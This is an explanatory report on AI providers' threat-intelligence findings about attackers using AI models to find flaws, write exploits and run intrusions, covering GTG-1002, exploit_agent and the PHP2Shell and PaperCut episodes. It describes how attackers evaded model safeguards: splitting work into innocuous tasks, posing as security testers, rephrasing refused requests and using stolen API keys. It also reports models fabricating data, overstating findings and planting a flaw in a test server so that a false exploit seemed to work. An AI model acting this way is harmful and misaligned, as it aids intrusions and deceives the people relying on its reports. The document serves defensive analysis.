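# Threat-intelligence reports on attackers' use of AI to find and exploit software flaws

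## What the reports are and what their authors can see

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which develop some of the most capable AI models, publish reports on people who misuse those models. The reports cover spying, fraud, propaganda and, increasingly, break-ins to computer systems. Much of what the public knows about attackers' use of AI comes from these reports.

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the software should forbid. For example, a home router might open its settings page to anyone who leaves the password field empty. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw, such as a short script that tries the empty password on every router it can reach. A flaw is a *zero-day* if attackers use it in real attacks before the manufacturer has released a patch. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's yearly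 count under this definition, which was 90 for 2025. Once the patch is out, the flaw is public and is called an *n-day*. Attackers can still use it on any router whose owner has not installed the update.

Breaking into a well-defended device takes more than one flaw. To control a phone, an attacker may need one exploit to run code in the browser, another to escape the browser's confinement and a third to take over the operating system. Exploits used in sequence form an *exploit chain*. Chains are hard to make. Researchers, brokers and companies sell them and other undisclosed exploits to governments and other buyers on the *exploit market*. *Commercial surveillance vendors* sell spyware together with the exploits that install it, mostly to governments.

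Attackers might use AI to find flaws and write exploits that they would otherwise have bought. The question is whether this *displacement* is happening. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) names two historical limits on cyber operations: the supply of working exploits and the supply of skilled people to use them. AI could ease either shortage. An attacker who has a model run a break-in with stolen passwords needs fewer skilled people, but that alone is no evidence of displacement.

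### Three series of reports

OpenAI began publishing these reports first, in February 2024. By October 2025 it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, according to *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025). The networks' activities included scams, covert influence campaigns and governments' attempts to control their populations, so hacking is only one of the subjects the reports cover.

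The Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* in January 2025 and updated it that November with *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). The tracker became roughly quarterly in 2026, with editions in February, May, September and November. GTIG has an unusually wide view for a model developer's team because it can see misuse of Gemini, Google's own model, and can also draw on its own tracking of attackers across the internet and on the casework of Mandiant, the Google unit that investigates break-ins for the victims.

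Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published threat reports in March, August and November 2025. The November report described GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out much of the attack. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for an actor it has seen abusing AI. Google uses its own labels, such as UNC2814. Anthropic's next report, published in September 2026, is much broader and covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, from cyber operations to biological misuse.

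### How a case comes to light

A provider's investigation usually begins on its own servers, where automated classifiers check customers' requests and the model's answers for signs of abuse. Outsiders can also prompt an investigation. For example, a tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic.

Investigators then look for other accounts and activity that belong to the same people. Sometimes their only evidence is behaviour. Anthropic found several clusters of extortionists with their own tools and workflows, and grouped them as suspected affiliates of one criminal collective, ShinyHunters, because their methods and aims matched. Another analyst might group them differently. Infrastructure, meaning the servers and domains behind an operation, is stronger evidence. In a case from Google's November 2025 report,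 the Iranian state-sponsored group TEMP.Zagros asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's command server and an encryption key. Google used them to disrupt the wider campaign.

Attributions, the statements of who is responsible, need careful reading. Anthropic writes that its attribution of the Russian espionage actor GTG-20006 is "consistent with public reporting" linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian hacking group. That is weaker than saying that the two are the same. It writes that the operators of GTG-10007 speak Chinese and likely live in Changsha, and that two of them are undergraduates at a university in Hunan. An investigator working from a victim's network would seldom learn so much about the operators.

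Reports can also state a level of confidence about something other than the attackers' identity. In May 2026 Google said it had "high confidence" that criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day, but it did not name the criminals. It inferred the use of AI from the style of the code, and it did not believe the model was Gemini.

Finally, the provider blocks the operation and publishes a report. OpenAI bans accounts and, where it sees fit, shares what it has learned with partners. Google disables accounts and other assets, and passes its observations to Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, which uses them to make Gemini harder to misuse. Anthropic bans accounts and informs authorities and other companies. All this takes time, and a case that Anthropic disrupted in December 2025 became public nine months later.

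A provider sees the preparation of an attack better than its result. Anthropic acknowledges that it loses sight of a propaganda operation once it goes live, and then depends on open-source research, other platforms' data and public reporting. It can see more of some break-ins, because the attackers had Claude run commands inside the victims' networks and the results came back through the model. Even then, it cannot check everything. When ShinyHunters affiliates broke into an energy company, Anthropic reported only that they claimed to be able to control the current of car chargers in customers' homes.

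### What investigators find without the provider's logs

Incident responders work from a damaged network and whatever the intruder left in it. They can establish what the intruder took, but they often cannot tell which AI model the intruder used, or whether the intruder used one at all, unless the tools contain evidence of it. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), written for the security company Palo Alto Networks, follows several campaigns in which the attackers' AI agents used standard hacking tools but left distinct traces of their own.

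Malware can contain more explicit evidence of AI use. In June 2025, Google found APT28, a Russian government-backed group, attacking Ukraine with a data-stealing program that generated its commands with a language model as it ran. The program's code contained the requests to the model. They went to Qwen, an openly available model, through the hosting platform Hugging Face, probably using stolen access tokens, so Google could not have seen them in the logs of its own model, Gemini.

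Attackers also leave their own servers open. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), an investigation for the security company NorForge, examines more than 20 exposed control panels of Cairn. Cairn is an agent framework, software that lets AI models plan an attack, run tools and act on the results with little human input. The panels showed how operators chose targets and directed their agents. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Reuters, October 2026) describes how a researcher watched for a couple of weeks as a Chinese-speaking hacker broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that evidence on exploit_agent, the system behind what Google believes is the first attack run by AI from end to end, also came from a staging server, where attackers keep tools and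 stolen data.

This is about as close to direct observation as outsiders get, but it provides only weak evidence of who the operators are. Google based its attribution of exploit_agent on Russian-language comments in the code, which suggest the programmer's language but not their employer. Snorre could say only that the panels were *likely* malicious, because a considerable number of apparently legitimate security testers had left theirs exposed too.

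### Blind spots, and which way each one leans

AI providers cannot see each other's logs. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that an attacker may use different models at different stages of an operation. Each company then sees only part of the operation, so its report will tend to understate how much of the work AI did. Google's investigators can see more than most, because Mandiant's cases include attacks that did not use Gemini.

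Models that run on the attacker's own computers leave a bigger gap in what providers can see. Anyone can download an *open-weight* model, whose internal parameters are public, and run or modify it. Its developer receives no record of the requests and has no account to ban. According to Otto, exploit_agent combined frontier models with locally hosted ones, so even a provider whose model was used would have seen only part of the activity. Attackers who take trouble over secrecy have the most reason to run models locally, so the providers' reports probably over-represent careless attackers and those who need the strongest commercial models.

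An attacker who uses stolen access to a model hides their identity from the provider, but usually not their conversations. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use a model and charges the use to the key's owner. Anthropic lists cover as one benefit of stealing a key, because the thief's activity appears to be the owner's. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, and a ShinyHunters affiliate used a single victim's key for about three weeks to attack others. The provider still processes every request in such cases, so its classifiers may detect the misuse. But stolen keys make attacks harder to attribute and any count of malicious accounts less reliable, because one attacker's activity can be spread across many innocent customers' accounts.

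Resellers also make it harder to tell which model an attacker is using. Anthropic describes a group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their credentials. An attacker who bought this access would be wrong about which model they were using. In February 2026, Google reported on Xanthorox, an underground service whose sellers presented it as an independent model although it relied on commercial ones. Some activity that seems to be hidden from the providers therefore passes through their servers.

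Selection, by contrast, makes attackers look more advanced than most of them are. Anthropic says that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. AI directly executed or orchestrated the attack in a majority of the cyber cases, but because Anthropic hand-picked them, readers can infer almost nothing about how common such attacks are. Google's May 2026 report finds that attackers most often use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting, and this is probably closer to the norm.

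The published cases are therefore a poor guide to the average attacker. They are more useful as a minimum for what the most capable attackers can do, since any cases the providers miss could only raise that minimum.

### How long the providers' view will last

How much the local-model gap matters depends on how good the local models are. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated on its *Open-weight models* page on October 16, 2026, that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity. That means the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had half a year earlier.

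Suppose closed models become able to do a useful hacking task in January. Until about July, an attacker who wants to use that ability has to go through a company that can watch and ban them. After that, the attacker can do the same task in private with an open model. A ban therefore sets a determined group back by about half a year, or less if the gap between closed and open models shrinks.

The gap between open models and the frontier may be shrinking. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured it at four to seven months for two recent open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap also depends on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities.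 It trailed both on ExploitBench, where a model has to develop working exploits. Doing well on a benchmark is not the same as breaking into a real system, and an attacker also needs hardware and some skill to run a large model. Still, none of these results suggests that providers will keep seeing most of the attacker activity that matters.

### Which models the attackers used

The record lags for another reason as well. In all the cyber cases of its September 2026 report, Anthropic found attackers using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, its strongest. (The one exception in the whole report was a case of distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs.)

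Anthropic points to the safeguards on these models, which it says greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Timing must be part of the explanation, because the cases go back to December 2025 and Anthropic released Mythos only in April 2026. Some misuse may also have escaped detection. Lack of interest is the least likely explanation, since one Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to get access to a pre-release Claude model and failed each time. Because the attackers in these cases used weaker models than the best that existed when the report came out, the cases cannot show what the same people would do with the strongest models.

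### What the publishers stand to gain

All of these publishers sell something, and alarming findings help those that sell security. Google published *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) on the same day as its November 2026 threat report, and the post promotes Google's Gemini-based defence product alongside the findings. Palo Alto Networks and NorForge are also security companies.

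Reassuring reports help to sell models. In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues at OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and do not gain novel offensive capability from the company's models. A month later, Google announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse". The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns only OpenAI's models and the second concerns AI abuse in general, but each suited its publisher. In a single report, Anthropic both warns gravely about what AI does for attackers and says that its best-protected models had no part in the hacking.

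None of this makes the findings false, and some of them reflect badly on the publisher. Google disclosed that Gemini first refused a China-linked attacker's request but, after the attacker rephrased it, gave help that could be used to exploit a compromised system. Outside confirmation is stronger evidence, where it exists. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported on the APT28 malware, using its own name for it. Microsoft described the hotel-WiFi method of GTG-20006 in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published. But Microsoft's report can confirm only how the attackers reached their victims. The evidence of what Claude contributed is in Anthropic's logs, so outsiders have to rely on the company's account.

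## AI as research assistant and operator of existing tools

In 2024, the government-backed hackers that Google tracked mostly asked AI for help that any programmer or office worker might want. By 2026, some attackers were letting AI run most of a break-in. Neither use requires a new exploit, but both are relevant to the exploit market because an attacker who can get in with stolen passwords and free tools has less reason to buy an exploit.

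### What hackers asked Gemini in 2024

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) is the baseline report and covers use of the Gemini web app. Google matched Gemini activity to government-backed groups it already tracked and found that groups from more than 20 countries had used the app.

Iranian groups used Gemini most. They researched defence organisations and weapons systems, and wrote material for phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or plant malware. Chinese groups asked questions an IT administrator might ask, such as how to install an Outlook plug-in silently on every computer in a network. North Korean groups asked for code to record from a webcam. They also asked for cover letters and salary figures, probably to help the country's IT workers get jobs at Western companies under false identities. Google saw only three Russian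 groups using Gemini, and they used it little. One asked for help rewriting publicly available malware in another programming language. Google suggested that Russian hackers might be avoiding a Western platform that could monitor them.

Vulnerability research focused on flaws that were already public and was among the most common uses, though Google doesn't give its overall share. For example, APT42, an Iranian group, asked for a list of critical vulnerabilities from 2023. Google writes that the group devoted most of its efforts to publicly known vulnerabilities, but this probably refers only to its vulnerability research, because Google also describes phishing as APT42's main focus. Other Iranian hackers asked how to exploit server-side request forgery, a well-known type of flaw that lets an outsider make a server send requests to systems the outsider cannot reach directly.

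Google concluded that AI helped these groups work faster and at higher volume, but saw no sign that they were developing novel capabilities. Google compared AI's usefulness to skilled hackers with that of Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, two toolkits that attackers already used. Attempts to get around Gemini's safeguards were basic. Some hackers pasted in prompts they had found online, and one group gave up after a refusal.

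This finding was fair for its time but narrow, because the Gemini web app was a chatbot that answered questions and couldn't run commands inside a victim's network. Attackers who wanted AI to do that would have used something else. Google has since changed its assessment, writing in November 2025 that attackers were no longer using AI "just for productivity gains" and describing "industrial-scale" use by May 2026.

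### OpenAI's cases from 2025

OpenAI found much the same pattern in attackers' use of ChatGPT. In June 2025 Nimmo and colleagues described ScopeCreep, Windows malware that a Russian-speaking developer hid in a fake copy of a crosshair tool for video games. The developer used each ChatGPT account to make one small improvement to the code, then abandoned it for a new account. The finished malware could steal passwords and hide from antivirus software, as plenty of malware can, and OpenAI saw no evidence that it had spread widely. The developer also pasted crash reports and code into ChatGPT, which let OpenAI see the servers that controlled the malware.

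The June report also covers accounts linked to two Chinese hacking groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. Their users mostly wanted help with scripts, server configuration and research on US military networks. Some had the model summarise vulnerability reports and suggest ideas for exploits. One user researched a system in which a language model would read the results of a network scan, write the next command, receive the output and continue from there. OpenAI does not report that anyone used such a system in an attack. A few months later, GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations with a system that worked on the same principle.

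Nimmo and colleagues added three cyber cases in October 2025:

- A Russian-speaking malware developer, whose openly malicious requests ChatGPT refused, asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.
- Korean-language accounts worked on malware and phishing. Their activity overlapped with a known campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions, but OpenAI could not say who they were.
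- Chinese-language accounts wrote phishing emails and debugged hacking tools. OpenAI judged their development work competent but unsophisticated. They discussed the finer points of encrypting their traffic and then used a simple fixed key.

OpenAI based its conclusion that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" on these cases. In each, it assessed whether ChatGPT gave attackers abilities that they could not have got from public sources. A tool that provides no such abilities can still save an attacker weeks of work. The case studies in OpenAI's February 2026 report cover scams and influence operations, so they do not update the conclusion about hacking.

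### GTG-1002, phase by phase

Anthropic's August 2025 report described "vibe hacking", a more direct use of AI in attacks in which the attacker sets a general goal and lets the model work out the details. In the reported case, the attacker got into networks through compromised VPNs, which employees use for remote access, and people still directed the operation closely.

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected GTG-1002, a campaign in which people did much less of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a framework built around Claude Code, a programming agent that can write and run commands. The framework divided an attack into small tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. These instances used network scanners, password crackers and similar tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting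 AI models to other software. Each task looked like routine technical work on its own, and the operators posed as employees of security firms testing their clients' defences.

A person started a campaign by giving Claude a target. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude then mapped the target's systems and looked for weaknesses with almost no guidance, working on several organisations at once and keeping separate records for each. In one breached network, it identified databases and other valuable systems without help.

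In Anthropic's example of the next phase, Claude scanned a target, found a server-side request forgery flaw, wrote an exploit for it and confirmed that the exploit worked. Iranian hackers had asked Gemini to explain this type of flaw a year earlier. After a person reviewed the findings and approved the attack, Claude used the exploit to get in and started exploring the internal network. Claude's part took one to four hours, and the person's took two to ten minutes.

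Once inside, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, tested which systems they opened and used them to get further in. People reviewed what it had collected and authorised access to the most sensitive systems. Claude then searched databases, copied data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. In a second worked example, this took Claude two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes, mostly spent approving the final selection of data to take. Claude kept written records throughout so that another operator could resume the work. Anthropic saw evidence that the group passed its access on to other teams, which would make Claude's work the first stage of a longer spying operation.

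GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. This estimate is uncertain because Anthropic derived it from the volume, speed and pattern of requests to Claude, and its logs would not show the time people spent building the framework or checking results in other programs.

The attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and what they built themselves was mainly the software that connected those tools to Claude. Claude did find vulnerabilities and write exploits, but in the systems of particular targets. A flaw in a customer portal that a company wrote for itself, for example, lets an attacker into that company and nowhere else. A zero-day in a widely used product, such as a firewall or a phone's operating system, may work against everyone who uses it.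 Buyers on the exploit market pay the most for flaws of that kind, which are usually much harder to find because the manufacturer and many outside researchers have already searched the same code. Anthropic does not report that GTG-1002 found any such flaws.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

Outsiders can check very little of this account. Threat reports usually include *indicators of compromise*, such as the internet addresses and files an attacker used, so that other organisations can search their own networks for them. The GTG-1002 report includes none, and it does not name the victims or show any of Claude's output. Anthropic says it notified authorities and shared information with affected organisations, so some people outside the company may be able to confirm parts of the account. Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators for several cases.

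Another objection is that the attackers broke into only a handful of their 30 targets. That is a modest result, but it is hard to say how modest without knowing how a human team would have done against the same organisations. Anthropic also started banning the attackers' accounts during the campaign. Failures also matter less when a person spends only minutes on each attempt.

Claude's unreliability is a stronger objection. Anthropic was the first to raise it, writing that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such checking would be hard to do in a human review of two to ten minutes. Either the worked example shows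 an attack that went unusually well, or the attackers did much of their checking where Anthropic could not see it.

Anthropic has also become more cautious about who was responsible. In 2025 it called GTG-1002 "a Chinese state-sponsored group", without setting out its evidence. By September 2026 it was calling the operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign". MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attackers and their methods, says the actor has a "likely China nexus". MITRE's account of the campaign closely follows Anthropic's, so it is not independent confirmation.

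These objections give little reason to doubt that Claude ran most of the steps in some real intrusions, but they weaken the claims about how well it did so and who was behind the intrusions.

### From one campaign to many

In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's operating model had "proliferated across every class of actors we investigated", including spies, criminals and hacktivists. Attackers no longer have to build their own framework, because anyone can download similar ones, such as PentAGI.

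The Russian espionage actor GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products could detect its malware. When a product detected it, the agents rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. People stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions. In one intrusion, the group used stolen credentials to take over the central account server of a North African government agency and copied more than 300,000 national identity records. A criminal actor, GTG-50020, attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one method that worked, with small changes for each target.

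Anthropic says many commentators worry about AI producing exploits at scale, but it concludes from such cases that the greater risk is AI making attackers faster at every stage of an attack. The cases in its report fit that view, although Anthropic hand-picked them.

### What most banned accounts were doing

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to showing ordinary misuse. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and uses ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, to classify what each account did. The sample is still not random, because it includes only accounts whose activity Anthropic knew in enough detail to classify.

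Most of the accounts used Claude to build things. Malware development was the most common specific use, found in 560 accounts (67.3 percent), and 64.7 percent used Claude to help disguise files or code. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) used it for *lateral movement*, or getting from one compromised computer to others on the same network. So the typical banned user in this period was still closer to the ScopeCreep developer than to GTG-1002, even though 80 percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, the agent GTG-1002 used.

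The study's text gives no separate share for writing exploits. ATT&CK groups exploit writing with malware development under the broad heading "Develop Capabilities", which covers 574 accounts, 14 more than malware development. Since one account can do both, that difference does not show how many people were writing exploits. Guru and colleagues report only that specialised actors were building more exploitation tools in the second half of the year.

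They also found a shift towards live attacks. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much Claude contributed and how much harm could follow. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the next six. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise, but the mix of activities also changed. Requests to build tools fell by 12 percent, while searches for user accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent and automated theft of data by 6.2 percent. The last two normally make sense only for someone who has already broken in.

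GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because Claude carried out the techniques and linked them together, which ATT&CK has no category for. Analysts have often judged an attacker's skill by counting techniques, but they would have missed the most serious case in the study that way.

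### A credential theft in under six hours

Google's September 2026 report describes a similar criminal case from the second quarter of the year. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker who was probably after money broke into an organisation's cloud systems. There the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for AI agents. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses and collected passwords and access keys. They fixed errors and changed internet addresses without an operator. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the breached organisation's systems.

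The attacker planned, built and ran the operation in less than six hours, and it compromised thousands of third-party credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* makes clear that the six hours began after the break-in to the cloud systems. According to the security news site CyberInsider, Google's researchers were struck by how quickly, and with how little supervision, the agents used existing hacking techniques. They saw no new techniques in the case.

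Other attackers in the report had made less progress. A China-linked espionage group tried to use Gemini to design an agent that would scan a target and decide what to do next, but never managed to build it. Google's view of how many attackers benefit from AI had still changed a great deal since January 2025, when it wrote that AI was not yet a "game-changer" for them. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), said in The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". This is a working assumption, but few of the cases published since then give reason to reject it. By the end of October, Google and Mandiant were giving advice on intrusions run with ready-made agent frameworks, in GTIG's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026).

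CyberInsider reported that, as of September, Google had still not seen attackers use AI to find a zero-day and exploit it against real targets without human help at any stage. But AI had already helped attackers with separate parts of that process.

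## AI used to write exploits for patched and unknown flaws

Anyone who has the old and new versions of a program can compare them to find the flaw that the patch fixed. An attacker who does this has limited time, because the exploit stops working on each system once its owner installs the patch. Without a patch, an attacker must first find a flaw in a program that may have millions of lines of code, and may search for months without finding a usable one.

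Only writing exploits for unknown flaws is a direct alternative to buying a zero-day, because buyers pay for exploits that work on fully updated systems, and an exploit made from a patch does not. Some attackers do not need a zero-day. A criminal who wants to take over a thousand web servers can choose ones that have not been updated, but an intelligence service that wants to read one minister's phone needs an exploit that works on that phone, even if it is fully updated.

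Starting from a patch is also easier for a language model, because there is much less code to study. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google therefore believes attackers may find it more efficient to use AI on n-days than to hunt for zero-days. But Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, cites a Mandiant estimate that exploitation now begins on average seven days before the patch comes out. A few flaws that attackers kept secret for a long time could account for much of that average, though somebody still exploited those flaws without a patch to compare.

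### exploit_agent

The system that Google calls exploit_agent automates writing exploits for patched flaws. It watches popular web applications for new patches and has language models compare the code before and after each one to infer the flaw. For example, if a new version checks whether a visitor is logged in before deleting a file, the old version presumably let anyone delete files. The system then drafts an exploit and launches it without asking anyone for approval.

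Web applications suit this method because many are open source, so the models can compare readable source code. For most commercial software, an attacker has only machine code to compare. exploit_agent rediscovers flaws that somebody else has already found and fixed, although Google describes this as "vulnerability discovery".

The evidence comes from a staging server that the operator left exposed. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the server held data stolen from victims, scripts for guessing passwords and scripts for installing *webshells*, small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. One script removed webshells that rival attackers had planted. Data about the victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites. A Russian comment in a configuration file described the AI model keys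 as keys for an "exploit_agent pilot", so this may have been an early trial. Another comment, which Riley quotes, told the user to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like a coding assistant addressing its user. Even if a model wrote the comments, they are evidence that the user worked in Russian.

The stolen data does not by itself prove that the AI-written exploits worked, because the operator could have got in by guessing passwords. Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at GTIG, told Information Age that the attacker had automated the whole process, from finding the vulnerability to using it "to gain unauthorised access to organisations" (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). In the same article, Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, more cautiously described a system set up to go from a patch to an attempted break-in.

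Vanderlee called it the first example that Google had identified, so there may have been earlier ones elsewhere. Anthropic had already described a similar pipeline in September. GTG-50020, the criminal actor that attacked about 30 AI companies, ran unsupervised agents that tested live web applications for common types of flaw and exploited what they found. Those agents looked for mistakes in each target's own site, whereas exploit_agent can turn one patch into an exploit for every site that runs the same unpatched software.

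### The PHP exploits that mostly failed

An automated system of this kind is limited by the quality of the exploits it writes. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP released patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an outsider run code on a web server. PHP is the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, including those built on WordPress, Drupal and Joomla. Otto reports that hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days, most of them nonfunctional and probably AI-generated.

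*There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (Taylor, 2026) explains one way the exploits failed. Many worked only on a server that already had another serious flaw, and in some cases the language model had added that flaw to the test server. The user could then see a successful attack that would not work on an ordinary PHP installation. Taylor's post is a polemic written on the day of the release, but specialists soon said much the same. In *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), Spencer McIntyre of the security company VulnCheck called many of the exploits "garbage and nonfunctional".

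The main obstacle was *address space layout randomisation*, a standard protection that puts a program's data in unpredictable places in memory. The PHP flaws let an attacker corrupt memory, but to gain control the attacker also has to know where things are. VulnCheck's researchers found a way around the protection within two days of the patch, and McIntyre said it was "far from trivial". On October 26, Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) reported that a researcher's honeypot, a decoy server meant to attract attacks, had recorded an attack that apparently succeeded. The attack first made the server leak part of its memory, then used addresses from the leak to run code. The protection had therefore delayed attackers for days rather than months. The report does not show whether AI wrote the exploit that got past it.

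Defenders made mistakes that week too. The security company Sophos reported a successful attack, then retracted the report. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, said that attackers using what looked like an AI agent had exploited the PHP flaws at a European government agency and reached its password data within two hours. Unit 42 later withdrew part of that account, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). It still says the attack happened but cannot confirm that the attackers got in through those flaws.

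The episode is an imperfect test of whether a model can write an exploit from a patch. Recorded Future's *PHP2Shell Exploitation* (2026) notes that technical details leaked before the release, and Amazon traced exploitation attempts back to October 17. Even so, it shows that a model can produce something that looks like an exploit much faster than a working one. It also shows that even a slow attacker has time to act. On October 22, more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services were running affected versions and only about one million had the fix, according to a count by the internet-scanning company Censys that Greig cites.

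### Public flaws that AI did exploit

Two months earlier, AI had done much better with two flaws in PaperCut, software that manages office printers. Attackers were already exploiting both as zero-days in late August, before the flaws became public. Riley reports that security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day of the disclosure. A campaign that broke into hundreds of organisations began four days after the disclosure, and its operator is believed to have used language models to build the exploits too.

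*Agents Gone Wild*, by GreyNoise, the company that tracked the campaign, reports that the attacker compromised 440 PaperCut installations in 48 countries, including those of 11 organisations in 26 seconds. *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) puts the number of victims at 395 organisations. In one case the attacker used access to the print server to gain full administrative control of the victim's network within minutes. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Attacker Uses Hundreds of AI Agents to Compromise 440+ Instances* (2026) describes the attacker as a suspected Russian speaker.

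The difference probably has more to do with the flaws themselves than with better models, since the two episodes were only weeks apart. Exploiting PHP meant defeating a protection against memory corruption, whereas attackers can exploit many web application flaws just by sending the right request to the right page. A system like exploit_agent can therefore be effective against web applications and still fail on a flaw like those in PHP.

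Attackers can also deal with unreliable exploits by testing them in bulk. In its May 2026 report, Google said that APT45, a North Korean group, used thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse publicly catalogued vulnerabilities one after another and check whether exploits for them worked. Google says this gave APT45 a collection of exploits that would be impractical to manage without AI, but does not link the collection to any particular break-in. Such a collection would be useful against organisations that are slow to update, but it would not replace a zero-day against those that update promptly.

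### The zero-day of May 2026

Google's May report also describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups working together had the exploit script, which could bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web browser. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a mass scale. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the attack before it began.

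The flaw was a logic error. The developer had written a fixed exception into the code that wrongly treated something as trusted. Google does not give the details, but a simple example would be a login page that requires a second code from everyone except visitors who seem to come from inside the company. An outsider who imitated such a visitor could skip the second code.

Traditional flaw-finding tools tend to miss errors of this kind. A *fuzzer* feeds a program huge amounts of malformed input to see whether it crashes, but these errors don't cause crashes because the program does exactly what its developer wrote. *Static analysis* tools examine code without running it, and mostly look for known dangerous patterns, such as a visitor's input reaching a sensitive command unchecked. A language model can compare the rule that everyone must give a second code with the exception elsewhere in the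 program and detect that the two conflict. Google adds that models still struggle with the complicated permission systems of large companies.

This makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but the direct evidence mostly concerns the script. The script was full of tutorial-style explanatory notes and had detailed help menus, a textbook layout and an invented score on the standard scale for vulnerability severity. Together these features are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but they would look much the same if a person had found the flaw and then asked a model to write the script. The invented score could have come from a session in which the model analysed the flaw, but a model might equally add one to any exploit it was asked to write.

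Google nevertheless has "high confidence" that AI supported both the discovery and the exploit. "Supported" could mean anything from finding the flaw unaided to confirming a person's suspicion. SC Media's *Google reports first known AI-assisted zero-day exploit in the wild* reports only that a model generated the exploit or assisted with it, and the evidence supports this narrower conclusion better. Records of the attacker's conversations with the model could show how it was used, but Google does not believe the model was Gemini, so it probably does not have them.

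The exploit also worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. Criminals can buy or steal those in large numbers, so it could have done serious damage. But it was worth less than an exploit that needs no password, and the case is weak evidence that AI can replace the most expensive exploits on the market.

### GTG-10007's search for new flaws

Anthropic has much better evidence that AI did the searching, because the work passed through Claude. GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group whose operators included two undergraduates, ran what Anthropic calls an "exploit foundry", a set of automated workflows that looked for vulnerabilities around the clock. One of the students had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing for a job in offensive operations at another.

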